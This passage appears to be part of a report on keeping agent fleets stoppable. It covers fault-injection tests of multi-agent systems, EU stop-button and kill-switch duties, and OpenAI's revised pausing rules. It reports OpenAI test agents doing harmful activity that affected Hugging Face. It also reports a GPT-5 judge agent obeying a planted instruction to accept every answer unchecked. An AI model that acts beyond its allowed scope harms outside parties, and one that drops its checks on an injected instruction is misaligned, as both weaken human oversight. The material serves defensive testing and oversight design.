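A company could wait for real failures to learn whether its breakers work. But according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for that. Engineers therefore plant faults on purpose, which they call fault injection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each planted fault with the response a fleet should show:

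| Planted fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| An agent answers too late | The orchestrator tries again, then escalates |
| An agent crashes during a task | The orchestrator gives the task to another agent |
| An agent delivers a false fact | A checking agent rejects it, and the fleet tries again |
| The first agent's error moves down the chain | A boundary between the stages stops it |

Retrying does little to correct the false fact. In tests by Chen and colleagues, retries did not fix silent faults, because the cause was still in the model's context.

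*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) planted 15 types of fault in three complete multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, with one agent judging each answer and sending faulty ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website by talking to each other. Each system ran once on GPT-5 and once on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. To create the faults, the researchers changed the agents' instructions, rewrote their outputs before the next agent received them, or repeated and misdirected their messages. They scored each system's robustness as the share of the tasks it had solved without faults that it still solved with them.

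| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | over 93% | not applicable |
| A plan that cannot work | 56% with GPT-5, 44% with DeepSeek-V3 | over 89% |
| One agent receives two conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79% with GPT-5, 91% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| A contradictory or vague task | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent must trust another's false output | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

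MetaGPT handled the message faults because fixed rules in its software remove duplicates and break loops. Faulty tool calls were also mostly harmless. The systems reacted in at least 85% of these cases and always repaired the call, though the final success rate after a repair was as low as 61% in some settings. Errors that gave no signal did far more damage. When plausible false facts replaced true ones, MetaGPT still solved 45% of the tasks it had solved without them when using GPT-5, and 23% when using DeepSeek-V3.

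In the last row of the table, the stronger model, GPT-5, did much worse because it obeyed a faulty instruction. The researchers had told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored this. The result is a reason to keep the most important checks in the harness, where a faulty instruction to an agent cannot switch them off. It is not a reason to use weaker models, because they also ignore good instructions.

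Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a checking loop neutralise more than 40% of the faults that ruin fixed sequences. That figure seems to rest on the gap between Table-Critic and MetaGPT for unworkable plans. The two systems did different tasks, so the loop may not explain the whole gap. The scores also come from single runs. Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without any fault. It would probably have failed some of those on a second try even without a fault, so its scores make the faults look more harmful than they were.

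The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can plant faults in messages, model calls and tool calls, but not yet in the agents' memory or coordination. It could reproduce the monitoring tool's false list, but not an outdated entry on a shared board. The paper on military systems proposes planting faults where one agent delegates to another, and using an existing list of 14 failure types to check that the tests cover each one.

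The shop could hold a drill on a few spare servers. The harness would report one busy test server as idle, and the people on call would measure how many agents act on the report, how long the stop takes, and whether the fault returns after the restart. Google recommends testing past the breaking point and watching the recovery, with spare capacity in case the protections fail. Its reason, that code nobody uses often doesn't work, applies equally to a stop procedure.

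### The legal duty to be able to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be supplied in a form that lets the people overseeing them interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The system must halt in a safe state. A button that cut every process at once might not meet this requirement if it left customer records half copied. The same people must also be able to override or reverse the system's output.

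Article 14 does not apply yet. Under an amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The shop's fleet would probably not count as high-risk. The article refers to one system and its overseers, and does not specify how a stop should reach agents that belong to another company.

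Investment firms that trade by algorithm already have a more precise duty. A 2017 EU regulation, whose text appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires them to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any trading venue. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers the kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

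A stop in the shop can cancel actions that are still waiting, provided that agents send them through a queue instead of carrying them out directly. It cannot recall a refund that the bank has paid, just as a kill function cannot take back a completed trade. The duty to identify the source is just as useful, because people can stop one branch and leave the others running only if every action carries the names of the agent that took it and the agent that ordered it.

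### OpenAI's new rules for pausing

In July 2026 OpenAI took days to detect harmful activity by hundreds of its own test agents, about 700 according to TechCentral.ie. The activity affected an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weak escalation contributed. Staff had seen early signs in late May, and OpenAI now thinks some of them should have led to a faster response.

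OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Its monitoring systems now page researchers and security engineers automatically when they classify a model's actions as dangerous or contrary to its developers' aims. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas previously uncertainty could lead to more waiting.

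Half an hour is still a long time for agents that act within moments. In the shop, it would be better to pause the agents at once and let a person release them after checking. Suppose half an hour of unchecked harm does 100 times as much damage as a needless pause of the same length. Pausing immediately then does less damage on average, even if only one alert in 50 is real. OpenAI is moving in this direction. Its stated goal is a system of graded responses, up to fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. How much useful work such rules interrupt depends on the rate of false alarms, which the statement doesn't include.

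OpenAI also restarted in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. In late August, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work was waiting for security upgrades. The largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
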